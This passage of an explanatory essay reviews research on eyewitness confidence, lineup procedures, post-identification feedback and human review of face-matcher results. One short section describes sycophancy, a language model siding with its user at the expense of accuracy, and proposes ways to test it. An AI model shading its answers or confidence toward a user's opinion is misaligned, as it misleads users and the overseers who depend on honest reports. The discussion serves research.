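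Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri (2006) studied 206 witnesses in four police departments in Hennepin County, Minnesota. Of the 175 who picked someone, 96 did so quickly and with absolute certainty. Seventy of those 96 already knew the suspect, so their picks are little evidence of how well witnesses remember strangers. Of the 26 who were identifying strangers, 25 picked the suspect. With five fillers for every suspect, only about 4 would have done so by picking at random. Witnesses who were slower or less certain picked the suspect about 60% of the time.

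The Houston study covered 348 lineups that the police department's robbery division ran in 2013. All the suspects were strangers to the witnesses, who rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 72 | 17 |
| "Strong tentative" | 28 | 33 |
| "Weak tentative" | 15 | 54 |

The least confident witnesses picked the suspect 22% of the time, not much more than the 17% expected by chance. The most confident picked him 81% of the time.

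Nobody knows which of these suspects were guilty, so the number of correct identifications has to be estimated. If the witness has never met the suspect, nothing in the lineup makes him stand out, and the administrator can't reveal who he is, an innocent suspect is as likely to be picked as any one filler. Witnesses should then pick about one innocent suspect for every five fillers they pick from lineups without the culprit. Seventeen confident filler picks therefore imply about three confident picks of innocent suspects, which leaves 69 of the 72 confident suspect picks, or 96%, correct. This estimate is slightly low, since some of the 17 fillers were probably picked from lineups that did contain the culprit. Fitting a signal-detection model to all the counts gave an estimated accuracy of about 97% for confident identifications and about 50% for hesitant ones, with an estimated 35% of the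 lineups containing a guilty suspect.

Wixted and Mickes write that *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (Cohen, Starns and colleagues, 2020) found that the model's estimates are valid only if the lineups are unbiased.

The main dispute about Houston is whether the lineups were unbiased. Researchers gave the descriptions from 30 of the lineups to 49 mock witnesses, who picked the suspect 18% of the time, almost exactly the chance rate. But a description covers only a few features, and critics, including Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023), objected that a suspect might stand out to the real witness in ways a mock witness would miss. For example, the witness might have seen the suspect's photo on social media, or detectives might have found him because he resembled a publicized picture of the culprit.

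Wixted and Mickes answered in 2025 with a version of the model in which innocent suspects can match the witness's memory better than fillers do. They first tried it on 200,000 simulated decisions from biased lineups, and it recovered the bias they had built in. When they fitted it to the Houston counts, they found no bias against innocent suspects and the same 35% base rate as before.

This is evidence against a general bias, but it can't rule out a few innocent lookalikes. The 348 lineups provide far less information than 200,000 simulated ones. The model also sorts suspects by how strongly witnesses respond to them, so it would tend to count an innocent man who closely resembles the culprit as guilty. If seven of the 69 "guilty" suspects were such men, accuracy would be 86% instead of 96%, and the table above would look the same.

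### When some of the conditions fail

*Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, by Wade, Nash and Lindsay, describes a 2017 survey in which the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan examined how often more than 600 US law enforcement agencies met these conditions. Departments frequently gave instructions that minimize the pressure to pick someone, but they used blind administrators, or explicitly asked witnesses how confident they were, less than a third of the time. A pristine lineup must meet all five conditions, so on these figures at least two thirds of lineups were not pristine.

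The share has probably risen. Wixted and Wells say that no US jurisdiction used blind administrators in 2001, but that eight states required them by law by 2017. The US Department of Justice drew on Wixted and Wells's report when it wrote its guidelines, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

Wade and colleagues point out that even if Wixted and Wells are right about pristine lineups, eyewitness evidence could still be unreliable if pristine lineups are rare. They add that a police department could follow every lineup rule and still test a memory that other people had already altered. Witnesses to the same crime often talk to each other before police interview them, and victims may talk to friends or medical staff first.

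Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) develop this into a serious objection in *Convicting with confidence?*. In their hypothetical case, a customer punches a store clerk. In the hospital, the clerk sees a newspaper photo of a man arrested for a similar attack, decides he is the same man, and takes the paper to the police, who put the man in a lineup. The clerk confidently picks him. The lineup could meet all five conditions, and officially it would be the clerk's first identification. Berkowitz and colleagues also looked at 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses in a national registry. In 321 of them, or 46%, a witness's memory first made police suspect the innocent person, for example because a victim thought she saw her attacker in the street. In such a case, the lineup may test whether the witness recognizes the man from the street rather than from the crime.

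Wixted and Wells showed that confidence is highly informative *if* a lineup is pristine. Mickes and colleagues worry that a judge might take this to mean *only if*, and tell jurors to ignore the witness's confidence whenever police broke a rule. That would often discard the best evidence available. In one of Mickes and colleagues' own experiments, 93% of suspect identifications were correct whether or not witnesses had been warned that the culprit might be absent. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues (2013), administrators steered witnesses toward the suspect. Witnesses who correctly picked a guilty suspect were as confident as usual, but those who gave in to the pressure and picked an innocent one were less confident.

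Even in an unfair lineup, confident witnesses are right more often than hesitant ones, although less often than in a fair lineup. Mickes and colleagues are right that breaking a rule doesn't make confidence worthless. But an overseer often needs to know how accurate a confident identification is, and the figure may no longer be 97%. For highly suggestive showups, in which the witness sees only the suspect, Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of confident identifications at roughly 80%. If that figure is based on equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, it would fall to about 68% in a city where only 35% of suspects are guilty. A juror who knows that the witness was certain and the procedure was poor can reasonably prefer this witness to a hesitant one, but shouldn't treat the identification as nearly conclusive.

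### What the DNA exonerations show

If confident first identifications are almost always right, they should be rare among the mistakes that DNA testing has exposed. In the best-known case, the first identification was hesitant. When police showed Jennifer Thompson a set of photographs, she took nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy." At the trial in 1985 she was certain that Ronald Cotton had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

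Citing a 2011 book by the law professor Brandon Garrett, Wixted and Wells say that most of the misidentified exonerees have a similar history. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher went further in 2018, writing that "in no such case was a witness both mistaken and highly confident" at the first test. Garrett disagrees, and *Convicting with confidence?*, which he co-wrote, sets out what his records contain.

Garrett reviewed the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States. Witnesses had misidentified the defendant in 190 of them, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of those. In 64 cases (40%), a witness had at some point picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34 (21%), witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 15 (9%) they had said that they never saw the culprit's face. At least one of these problems appeared in 91 of the 161 cases (57%), and some cases had more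 than one. In the other 70, the records don't show how confident the witness was at first. Few police departments wrote down witnesses' initial confidence in the 1980s and 1990s, and someone recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

The 91 cases are decent evidence. Witnesses who become more certain over time usually remember having been certain all along, so one who admits at trial to early doubts probably had them. There may well be more such cases among the 70. But the records can't support the claim that *none* of those 70 witnesses was confident from the start, and Berkowitz and colleagues are right to object. They were especially troubled that Wixted had told a New York jury in 2019 that a witness's initial confidence was the most important factor.

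Wixted and Mickes (2025) say it would be wrong to read their message as "confidence trumps all", and that each case needs its own analysis. They now make the narrower claim that researchers have rarely documented a confident mistake on the first test in a DNA case. That is true, but it is weak evidence because police rarely recorded witnesses' confidence at all.

Even with better records, exonerations could not give an error rate, because they include only errors and the rate also depends on the number of correct identifications. Suppose 30 of the 70 witnesses had been certain from the start. That would be alarming if American witnesses had made 100 confident identifications in those years, but reassuring if they had made 100,000. Berkowitz and colleagues note that no database counts how many arrests or trials in a year rely on a witness, let alone how sure the witness was.

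The two sides agree about hesitant witnesses. Berkowitz and colleagues accept that low initial confidence may be a warning sign, and Wixted and Wells think it should outweigh everything else in the case, including good light and a long look at the culprit. Neither side would rely on the confidence a witness expresses in court.

### Poor views, long delays and faces of another race

Jury instructions in Massachusetts invite jurors to trust an identification less when conditions were bad for memory, such as a brief view, a long delay or the presence of a weapon. Wixted and Wells doubt that this is good advice about confident witnesses. If witnesses become less confident when they had a poor view, those who are still confident may be just as accurate as confident witnesses who had a good view. By contrast, the optimality hypothesis, which the psychologist Kenneth Deffenbacher proposed in 1980,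 holds that confidence predicts accuracy less well as conditions get worse.

Experiments on exposure and delay mostly support Wixted and Wells. Palmer, Brewer and colleagues (2013) gave participants either 5 or 90 seconds to look at a person and tested them either immediately or a week later. The short look and the delay each made memory worse overall, but confident identifications of suspects were about equally accurate in every condition. Read, Lindsay and Nichols (1998) found much the same after delays of up to nine months. In two studies by Carlson and colleagues, seeing a weapon harmed memory but did not affect the accuracy of confident witnesses.

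The evidence on distance fits the theory less well. In the large online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, described in the previous section, confident identifications were still about 89% correct at 210 feet. But Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,762 participants to simulated distances of 3, 10 or 20 meters, and found that roughly 97% of about 121 confident suspect identifications were correct at 3 meters, compared with 63% of about 19 at 20 meters.

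Wixted and Mickes, who calculated these figures from the published graphs and tables, stress that there were so few confident identifications at 20 meters that a handful of participants who weren't taking the task seriously could, they argue, have lowered the accuracy. That may explain part of the drop. But 37% of the 19 identifications at 20 meters is about seven innocent suspects. Since each of these represents six picks, around 40 people must have confidently picked someone from a lineup without the culprit. The same calculation for 3 meters gives a little over 20. Because the experimenters assigned people at random, careless participants should have been equally common at every distance, so carelessness doesn't easily explain why confident errors roughly doubled.

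Participants in the 20-meter condition could barely tell the culprit from anyone else (*d*′ was 0.29, against 1.58 at 3 meters). Ayala's participants did better at three times that distance, so distance alone doesn't show how good a memory is. Witnesses probably compensate well for moderately poor conditions and badly for extreme ones. Wixted and Mickes consider the extreme case unresolved. They point out that real witnesses, unlike participants in an experiment, can tell police they didn't see the face well enough to try.

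Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) divided the Houston cases by how many of seven viewing conditions, such as lighting and length of exposure, had been poor. Of the confident picks, 87% were of the suspect when at most one condition was poor, compared with 71% when two or more were. They concluded that a bad view makes even confident witnesses less accurate.

That is true if filler picks count as errors. To measure errors among suspect picks alone, Wixted and Mickes looked for comparable groups in Ayala's experiment, where they could check who was guilty. At 10 and 60 feet, 88% of confident picks were of the suspect, and at 110 and 160 feet 73% were, which is very close to the two Houston figures. Among the suspects picked, 98% were guilty at the shorter distances and 96% at the longer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So filler picks can rise sharply while mistaken identifications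 of suspects rise only slightly, as long as the lineup is fair. If the suspect stands out, many of the extra errors will be picks of the suspect instead of fillers.

The evidence on race is mixed. People are generally worse at recognizing faces of another race, but Dodson and Dobolyi (2016) found that confident identifications were about equally accurate for same-race and other-race faces. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* (Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, February 2026) tested White and Asian participants. Each watched four mock crimes, two with White culprits and two with Asian ones, and then saw lineups that presented the faces one at a time. Asian participants were about equally accurate with both groups. White participants were more accurate with White faces, and their confidence was better calibrated for those faces, except at medium-high confidence, where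 there was no difference. Töredi and colleagues see this as support for the optimality hypothesis.

The two findings can both be true, because only calibration counts filler picks as errors. If confident witnesses were right 90% of the time for one group of faces and 80% for the other, counting filler picks as errors, their identifications of suspects in a fair six-person lineup would be 98% and 96% accurate. A White witness's "90% sure" may therefore correspond to a different accuracy rate for Asian faces without making a confident identification of an Asian suspect much less reliable. As with distance, this holds only if the fillers attract their share of the errors. A witness who sees only the broad features of an unfamiliar group may find the suspect and the fillers equally plausible, or may focus on the one detail that makes the suspect different.

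### Rejections, children and weak face recognizers

Confidence predicts accuracy less well when the witness picks nobody. A witness may reject a lineup because the culprit isn't in it, or because he is but the witness's memory is too poor to recognize him. In the 2006 study by Brewer and Wells, accuracy rose much less with confidence among witnesses who rejected the lineup than among those who picked someone.

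A rejection is evidence that the suspect is innocent, and in the data that Wixted and Wells analyzed, a confident rejection was stronger evidence than a hesitant one. Picking a filler is also evidence of innocence, since the witness has found someone who looks more like the culprit than the suspect does. Neither points to innocence as strongly as picking the suspect points to guilt, but they add up when there are several witnesses. Clark and Wells (2008) used laboratory results to estimate the probability of guilt when one witness picks the suspect and two others reject the lineup or pick fillers. In most such combinations, the suspect was more likely innocent than guilty. Yet in a 2012 survey, 37% of US agencies said they wrote no report of a lineup if the witness didn't identify the suspect, so a prosecutor in one of those places might see only the single confident identification.

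The 97% figure also comes entirely from adults, and children are more often confident and wrong. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which children under 11 tended to be overconfident in their mistaken identifications, and another study in which confidence was less informative for witnesses aged 40 or older, who make up a large share of real witnesses.

People also differ greatly in how well they recognize faces. Berkowitz and colleagues describe work by Grabman, Dodson and colleagues in which people with weak face recognition were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. If that figure counts filler picks as errors, the share of suspect identifications that were correct would be higher, but these witnesses were still much less accurate than their confidence implied. Police could measure a witness's face recognition after the crime with a short test,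 which they can't do for the light or the distance.

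## How suggestion and feedback contaminate confidence

A witness can become more confident after an identification without remembering the culprit any better. In experiments, a single remark from the person running the lineup is enough to cause this. Seeing the same face again can also mislead a witness by making an innocent person seem familiar.

### Jennifer Thompson and Ronald Cotton

In the summer of 1984, a man raped Jennifer Thompson in her home in Burlington, North Carolina. She helped police make a composite sketch, and they later showed her photographs of six men, who did not include the rapist, Bobby Poole. According to Wixted and Wells, all six were suspects, so police could have charged whichever man she picked.

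Thompson narrowed the photographs down to two men before settling on Ronald Cotton. Gronlund and Benjamin report that she said, "Yeah. This is the one," and then, "I think this is the guy." Wixted and Wells class this as a low-confidence identification. Her hesitation of nearly five minutes supports them, but "This is the one" would sound certain on its own, and a confidence rating would have been easier to interpret. Police then held a live lineup in which Cotton was the only man she had seen before. She picked him again, saying, "This looks the most like him," which only compares him with the other men in the lineup.

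Police gave her feedback that supported her choice, and her confidence grew. By the trial she was certain, and the court sentenced Cotton to life plus 54 years. In 2000, after DNA evidence had cleared him, she wrote of the photo lineup: "I was completely confident. I was sure." She no longer had a reason to persuade anyone of his guilt, so she was probably sincere, but she hadn't felt that confident at the time.

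Wixted and Wells explain such changes by treating confidence as the witness's belief about whether this is the right person, based on whatever the witness knows. At a properly run first lineup, the witness knows only how well a face matches memory. Later, the witness may also know that an officer seemed pleased or that another witness picked the same man. The witness can reasonably feel surer after learning these things. But the jury then hears the detective's suspicion twice, from the detective and through the witness's certainty, and may count it as two separate pieces of evidence.

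### A remark after the lineup

Thompson received feedback and saw Cotton's face repeatedly, so we can't tell from her case how much each contributed. Experiments can test them separately. In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed participants a crime and then a lineup without the culprit, so every identification was wrong. They told some participants, "Good, you identified the suspect," told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Then they asked how confident the participants *had been* when they made their choice. Participants who had heard the praise remembered being more confident than those who had heard nothing, and those who had heard they were wrong remembered being less confident, even though the remarks came after the choice and could not have affected their confidence at the time.

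*The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014), a meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass, combined experiments on this effect with about 7,000 participants. Smalarz (2015) summarizes the main result in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*. Among mistaken witnesses, 6% of those who received no feedback reported confidence of 80% or more, compared with 29% of those who were told they were right. If confidence follows a bell curve, this difference amounts to the whole curve moving up by one standard deviation.

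The slides *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* list the effect of praise on several other answers:

| Question | Increase, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| How certain were you? | 0.98 |
| How willing would you be to testify? | 0.98 |
| How good a basis did you have for the identification? | 0.90 |
| How easy was it to identify the man? | 0.86 |
| How good was your view? | 0.58 |
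| How closely were you paying attention? | 0.48 |

The US Supreme Court has told judges to consider a witness's certainty, view and attention when they decide whether an identification is reliable. One remark to a witness can inflate what the witness reports about all three. If a judge checks the witness's certainty against their account of the view, the two may agree only because the same remark inflated both.

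Praise also inflates the confidence of accurate witnesses, but by less, so confidence becomes a poorer guide to who is right. If a group had equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses and all of them were praised, 29% of the mistaken ones would be at least 80% confident. Even if every accurate witness were that confident too, at most about 78% of the confident identifications would be correct.

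Feedback to witnesses may also leave people who watch their testimony unable to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Smalarz describes a 2014 experiment in which she and Wells filmed witnesses testifying and asked other participants whether they believed them. Without feedback, participants believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones. When the witnesses had received praise, participants believed about 63% of each group. Smalarz's 2015 experiment did not find this impairment, so the effect on observers is less certain than the effect on witnesses.

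Wells and Bradfield think the effect occurs because witnesses don't store a clear record of how confident they felt or how good their view was. When asked later, they work out an answer from what they now know. A witness who has apparently picked the right man concludes that the view must have been good. To test this, Wells and Bradfield had witnesses think privately about their confidence and their view for three minutes before any feedback, and the effect largely disappeared.

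A long wait before feedback does not seem to protect witnesses, which suggests that time to think was not what helped. In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, Wells, Olson and Charman (2003) studied 253 mistaken witnesses, giving some feedback at once and others 48 hours later. The delay made no difference, and neither did waiting two days after the feedback to ask the questions. Praise distorted the witnesses' answers, but telling them they were wrong did not, unlike in the 1998 experiment. A prosecutor's encouraging comment days after the lineup may therefore do as much harm as an officer's comment on the spot.

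Asking witnesses whether feedback influenced them doesn't help, because most say it didn't, and they are affected just as much as those who say it did. Recording witnesses' answers before any feedback may not solve the problem either. Smalarz videotaped some witnesses' answers before giving them feedback, and showed some of the recordings to the people judging the testimony. Recording the answers did not appear to protect the later testimony from the feedback, and showing the recordings did not appear to correct people's judgments of it. This gives some support to Wixted and Wells's view that jurors should judge an identification using *only* the first confidence statement, rather than hearing it alongside the later testimony.

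### Administrators who know the suspect

A lineup administrator can influence a witness without commenting on the witness's choice. *Lineup Administrators' Expectations* (Garrioch and Brimacombe, 2001) describes an experiment in which 52 participants watched a simulated theft and another 52 each showed one of them a lineup. The researchers led some administrators to believe that the thief was number 3, 5 or 6, and told the others nothing about his position. He wasn't in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person their administrator expected were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation.

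The administrators had a script and instructions to give no feedback. Afterward, all of them believed they had given none, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none. But videotapes showed that the administrators' tone and body language after the witness's choice varied with what the administrators expected. The experiment had four conditions and only 52 pairs, too few to measure the effect precisely, but it does show that good intentions and a script can fail to prevent it.

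Blind administration prevents such reactions and also protects the written record. Wixted and Wells describe a 2014 experiment by Rodriguez and Berry in which blind administrators recorded every pick, while administrators who knew who the suspect was often left out filler picks. Since a filler pick is evidence that the suspect is innocent, omitting it can make the case against him look stronger even if the witness's confidence is unaffected.

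*Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses’ Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) demonstrated that an administrator can contaminate the evidence even in a double-blind lineup. And however well police run the lineup, most witnesses eventually learn whether they picked the suspect, if only because prosecutors charge him. Blind administration can therefore help protect the confidence statement a witness makes on the spot, but not what the witness says about their confidence months later.

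### Seeing the same face again

A witness has to study a face in a lineup to decide whether it belongs to the culprit, and this creates a new memory of the face. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* explains that the face will then seem more familiar at any later test, even if the witness first answered "no". The witness may forget where this familiarity came from and attribute it to the crime. Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021), in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, therefore recommend against testing a witness on the same suspect twice, and they count a courtroom identification as a test.

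The case of Charles Don Flores prompted their paper. In 1998 a woman in a Dallas suburb saw two men enter her neighbor's house shortly before someone shot the neighbor dead. She described one of them as a white man with shoulder-length hair. Police showed her a lineup containing Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, and she picked nobody. At his trial the next year, she confidently identified him. Flores went to death row. Seeing his face in the lineup may well have contributed to the identification, but it may not have been the only cause, since over a year had passed and police had also had her hypnotized.

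In the signal-detection model, added familiarity produces confident errors. In the earlier example, making every face one standard deviation more familiar, with the criteria unchanged, cut high-confidence accuracy from 95% to 81%. That example assumed equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects. If 35% of suspects are guilty, as in the Houston estimate, the same shift cuts high-confidence accuracy from 91% to about 70%.

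None of this would happen if the witness also raised the criterion for high confidence by one standard deviation, but a witness who can't tell where the familiarity came from doesn't know to do that. Praise can produce the same answers without changing the face's familiarity, because lowering every criterion by one standard deviation has exactly the same effect on the witness's answers as making every face one standard deviation more familiar.

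Experiments show that repetition affects whom witnesses pick. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) reviews a study by Hinz and Pezdek in which the culprit appeared in a second lineup. When all the fillers were new, 76% of witnesses picked him. When one filler had also been in the first lineup, only 42% did. People repeat errors partly because a face is familiar and partly because some want to be consistent. In another study reviewed in the paper, 88% of people who identified someone shown to them alone picked the same person from a later lineup, whether or not they had been right the first time.

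The evidence that repetition alone raises *confidence* is weaker. Lin and colleagues showed the whole lineup twice, so that the fillers would become as familiar as the suspect, in two experiments with 591 and 883 participants. The share of participants who picked someone rose from 59% to 71% in the first experiment and from 67% to 79% in the second, but participants identified the culprit no more often. About two thirds of those who wrongly picked someone from a lineup without the culprit made the same choice again. Yet confidence did not rise, and highly confident identifications were still highly accurate the second time.

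This can be reconciled with the model, which predicts more confident errors even if every face gains familiarity. The increase in picking corresponds to a shift of at most about a third of a standard deviation. With a shift that small and equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, the model predicts that high-confidence accuracy will fall only from 95% to about 91%, which would be easy to miss. Among earlier studies that repeated only the suspect, one found that confidence rose and another found no change. Repetition is a well-established cause of mistaken picks, but a rise in confidence as large as Thompson's may also require feedback.

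### People who check a machine's match

An unchanged face matcher will compute the same similarity score for the same two images, whatever a detective says or believes about the suspect's guilt. But many organizations have a person check the match, and the software's result can influence that person much as an officer's remark influences a witness.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured this with 376 volunteers. Each judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". One group saw only the photographs. The other two groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one of these groups that the labels came from a computer and the other that they came from a human. Half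 of the volunteers who saw labels saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

The labels nevertheless shifted judgments by a full step on the scale, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain". Volunteers said they trusted computers more than people to identify someone, but labels from both sources had a similar effect. In an earlier experiment, Fysh and Bindemann also found that people followed labels, and they suggested that the labels distracted people from the faces. Distraction should have made people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but Howard and colleagues found that people did not get worse. The label changed how much similarity people required before they answered "same person".

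Volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but a "same person" label made them more willing to overlook those differences. When software reports a false match, its answer is always "same person", so it pushes reviewers toward accepting the errors they are there to catch. Telling reviewers to disregard the software may not solve the problem. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants in one early experiment followed the labels despite instructions to ignore them.

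Reviewers rely on the software more when the faces are harder to judge. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that a later study replicated Howard and colleagues' result and found a larger bias when the faces were masked. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports the same effect of masks. Reviewers also rely on the software more under time pressure. They are therefore likely to provide the least independent check when they are hurried and the image is poor, which is when an independent check is most needed.

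An accurate system can still make its reviewers more accurate. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarizes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people saw the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. They did better than they had without help, but worse than the system would have alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers and failed to correct some of its errors.

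Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how many false matches people can catch when they haven't been told the software's answer. They compared photographs of about 2,000 people using four commercial face matchers, setting each matcher's threshold at several levels, from one false match in a thousand comparisons to one in a million. They then chose some of the highest-scoring pairs of different people in each range and showed them to 801 untrained reviewers, along with a few true matches.

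Reviewers caught some of the false matches, and their success depended on which matcher had made the error. They caught fewer at the stricter settings, likely because a strict threshold removes the pairs that look obviously different and leaves mostly pairs that people find hard too. The experiment used only 39 different pairs, chosen to be difficult, so it can't give a typical rate for everyday reviews. But it shows that an overseer can't measure the share of false matches reviewers miss at one threshold and assume it will be the same at a stricter one.

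Reviewers who know that the software has reported a match would probably catch fewer of these errors, though Edakoth and colleagues did not test this. Hiding the score may not be enough, since a reviewer who receives only reported matches can guess what the software decided. An agency could mix in pairs of similar-looking people it knows to be different. Like fillers in a lineup, these pairs would reveal errors, because the agency would know that a reviewer who accepted one was wrong.

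### Confidence that depends on the conversation

Language models and vision-language models are open to suggestion in a way that a fixed face matcher isn't. A chatbot normally bases its answer, and any confidence it states, on the whole conversation. If a user uploads two photographs and adds, "I'm fairly sure this is the same man," the comment becomes part of the input. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to side with its user at the expense of accuracy.

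In Kim and Kang's experiment, described in the first section, the surrounding text greatly changed the probability that models gave to the same answers. But the experiment compared prompts rather than users' agreement or objections, so we can't tell from it how far a user's opinion would move a model's confidence. We also can't infer this from the shifts of one standard deviation in praised witnesses' confidence and one step in face reviewers', because a model may react more, less or in a different pattern than people do.

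Howard and colleagues' design would need little change to test models. A tester could give a model the same face pairs with a "same person" hint, a "different people" hint and no hint, and record its answer and confidence each time. If the hints shifted only the model's threshold for answering "same person", its confidence would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions with the same hint. If they raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, as praise does for witnesses, confidence would become a less useful guide to accuracy, even among questions with the same hint.

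A hint given before the first answer can affect both the answer and its confidence, as when an officer tells a witness that the culprit is in the lineup, whereas a later objection can affect only what the model writes next. If the operator has saved the first answer and its token probabilities, the rest of the conversation can't change that record. An overseer can then compare the model's confidence before and after the user objected, without asking the model how sure it had been.

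## Simultaneous and sequential lineups: comparing candidates or judging each alone

Even when nobody prompts a witness, the way police show the faces can affect the answer. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the photographs together. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees them one at a time and says yes or no to each. Usually the first "yes" ends the lineup or is the only one that counts.

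Lindsay and Wells introduced the sequential lineup in 1985 to reduce relative judgment, in which a witness compares the faces in a lineup and picks the one that looks most like the culprit. A witness who sees six faces together may choose this way. This works if the culprit is in the lineup, but if he isn't, the face most like his may be the innocent suspect's. A witness who sees one face at a time can't compare it with those still to come. According to the theory, the witness therefore has to make an absolute judgment, comparing each face only with memory.

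In their experiment, the innocent suspect closely resembled the culprit. Witnesses picked him from 42% of simultaneous lineups and 17% of sequential ones. Correct identifications were also lower with sequential lineups, at 50% compared with 57%. Wixted and Mickes rank this line of research among the most influential in experimental psychology. They cite a 2013 survey in which 30% of US law enforcement agencies had adopted sequential lineups, at least as an option.

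### Fewer mistakes and fewer culprits

In 2011 Steblay, Dysart and Wells published a meta-analysis of 72 tests comparing simultaneous and sequential lineups, from 23 laboratories and with 13,143 witnesses. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted quote its averages in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* for published experiments that tested adults on both formats, with and without the culprit. When the culprit was present, witnesses picked the culprit from 52% of simultaneous lineups and 44% of sequential ones. When the culprit was absent, they picked the innocent suspect from 28% of simultaneous lineups and 15% of sequential ones.

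Suppose a police force runs 1,000 lineups, half of which contain the culprit. On these figures, switching to sequential lineups would lead witnesses to identify 65 fewer innocent suspects and 40 fewer culprits. The share of identified suspects who are culprits would rise from 65% to 75%. If only 35% of the lineups contained the culprit, witnesses would identify about 85 fewer innocent suspects and 28 fewer culprits.

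Steblay and colleagues considered the sequential format superior because its ratio of correct to false identifications was higher, at 2.93 instead of 1.86. But that ratio also rises when witnesses become more cautious. The 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells shows how large this effect can be. All the witnesses saw simultaneous lineups and had to identify two people. For one of them, a thief, the ratio was 9 when every identification counted, 16 when only those made with at least 70% confidence counted, and 43 when the threshold was 90%. The lineup and the witnesses' memories were the same in all three cases. As the ratio rose, the share of culprits identified fell from 37% to 9%.

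So we can't tell from the averages in the meta-analysis which format is better. We would need to know what share of culprits witnesses pick from simultaneous lineups when they are cautious enough to pick only 15% of innocent suspects. If that share were above 44%, the simultaneous format would be better, and if it were below, the sequential one would be. Palmer and Brewer (2012) tried to work this out by fitting a signal-detection model to earlier studies. They estimated that witnesses told culprits from innocent suspects about equally well in both formats and were more cautious in the sequential one.

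### Comparing the formats at equal caution

In 2012 Mickes and colleagues used confidence ratings to draw the whole ROC curve for each format, instead of estimating it from a single pair of rates. Their participants watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an empty office, solved anagrams, and then saw one lineup. Each participant saw a different random selection of fillers who matched the thief's description, taken from a Florida database of offenders.

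Among 598 students in a laboratory, the partial area under the curve was 0.13 for simultaneous lineups and 0.09 for sequential ones, a statistically significant difference. Among 631 people online, the areas were 0.22 and 0.20, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment, with 556 people, used an altered photograph of the thief as the innocent suspect. The two curves were almost the same, again with a slight, nonsignificant advantage for simultaneous lineups.

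Mickes and colleagues used the online results to show that the ratio can be higher for the worse format. Suppose witnesses who see a simultaneous lineup pick someone if they are at least 10% sure, but those who see a sequential lineup do so only if they are at least 60% sure. Simultaneous witnesses then identify 53.0% of culprits and 9.8% of innocent suspects, a ratio of 5.4. Sequential witnesses identify 35.9% and 5.6%, a ratio of 6.4. But if police used the simultaneous lineup and acted only on identifications made with at least 70% confidence, they would have 43.2% of culprits and 5.7% of innocent suspects. That is 7.3 percentage points more culprits than with the sequential lineup, at almost the same risk to innocent suspects.

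A larger experiment found no trade-off. Seale-Carlisle, Wetmore and colleagues, in *Designing police lineups to maximize memory performance*, describe five experiments with over 14,000 participants, mostly on features that distinguish British from American lineups. In the first, 1,907 people saw video clips of nine men, either one at a time or all together on the screen. Those who saw the men together identified the culprit more often (27% against 20%) and an innocent suspect slightly less often (an estimated 7% against 8%). Most of the other features they tested, such as using video instead of photographs, made little difference.

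Seale-Carlisle and colleagues list seven earlier studies in which the curves favored simultaneous lineups and one, from 2018, in which they favored sequential ones. In at least two of the seven, the difference could have been due to chance. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues also report that the ratio of correct to false identifications favored simultaneous lineups in these studies, so the original finding did not replicate even on the measure it was based on. Analyses of real lineups from two police departments, one of them Houston's, also favored simultaneous lineups.

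Police policy has changed too. The International Association of Chiefs of Police had recommended sequential lineups since 2006 but withdrew this advice in 2016, calling both formats valid. In January 2017 the US Department of Justice told federal agencies that they could use either. Accepting both is reasonable because, although the evidence mostly favors simultaneous lineups, their advantage is often small.

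### Why seeing the faces together might help

Wixted and Mickes (2014) proposed that comparing faces helps witnesses. Police choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit. If the witness described a young white man with short dark hair, everyone in the lineup has those features, so they can't help tell a guilty suspect from an innocent one. A witness who sees a single face may still be impressed by how well it fits the description, while one who sees all six together can notice what they share, ignore it, and concentrate on features that differ, such as the shape of the jaw.

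One mathematical version of this theory says that witnesses compare the strongest match with the average of the whole lineup. Suppose the six faces have these memory strengths for two different witnesses:

| | Six memory strengths | Strongest | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
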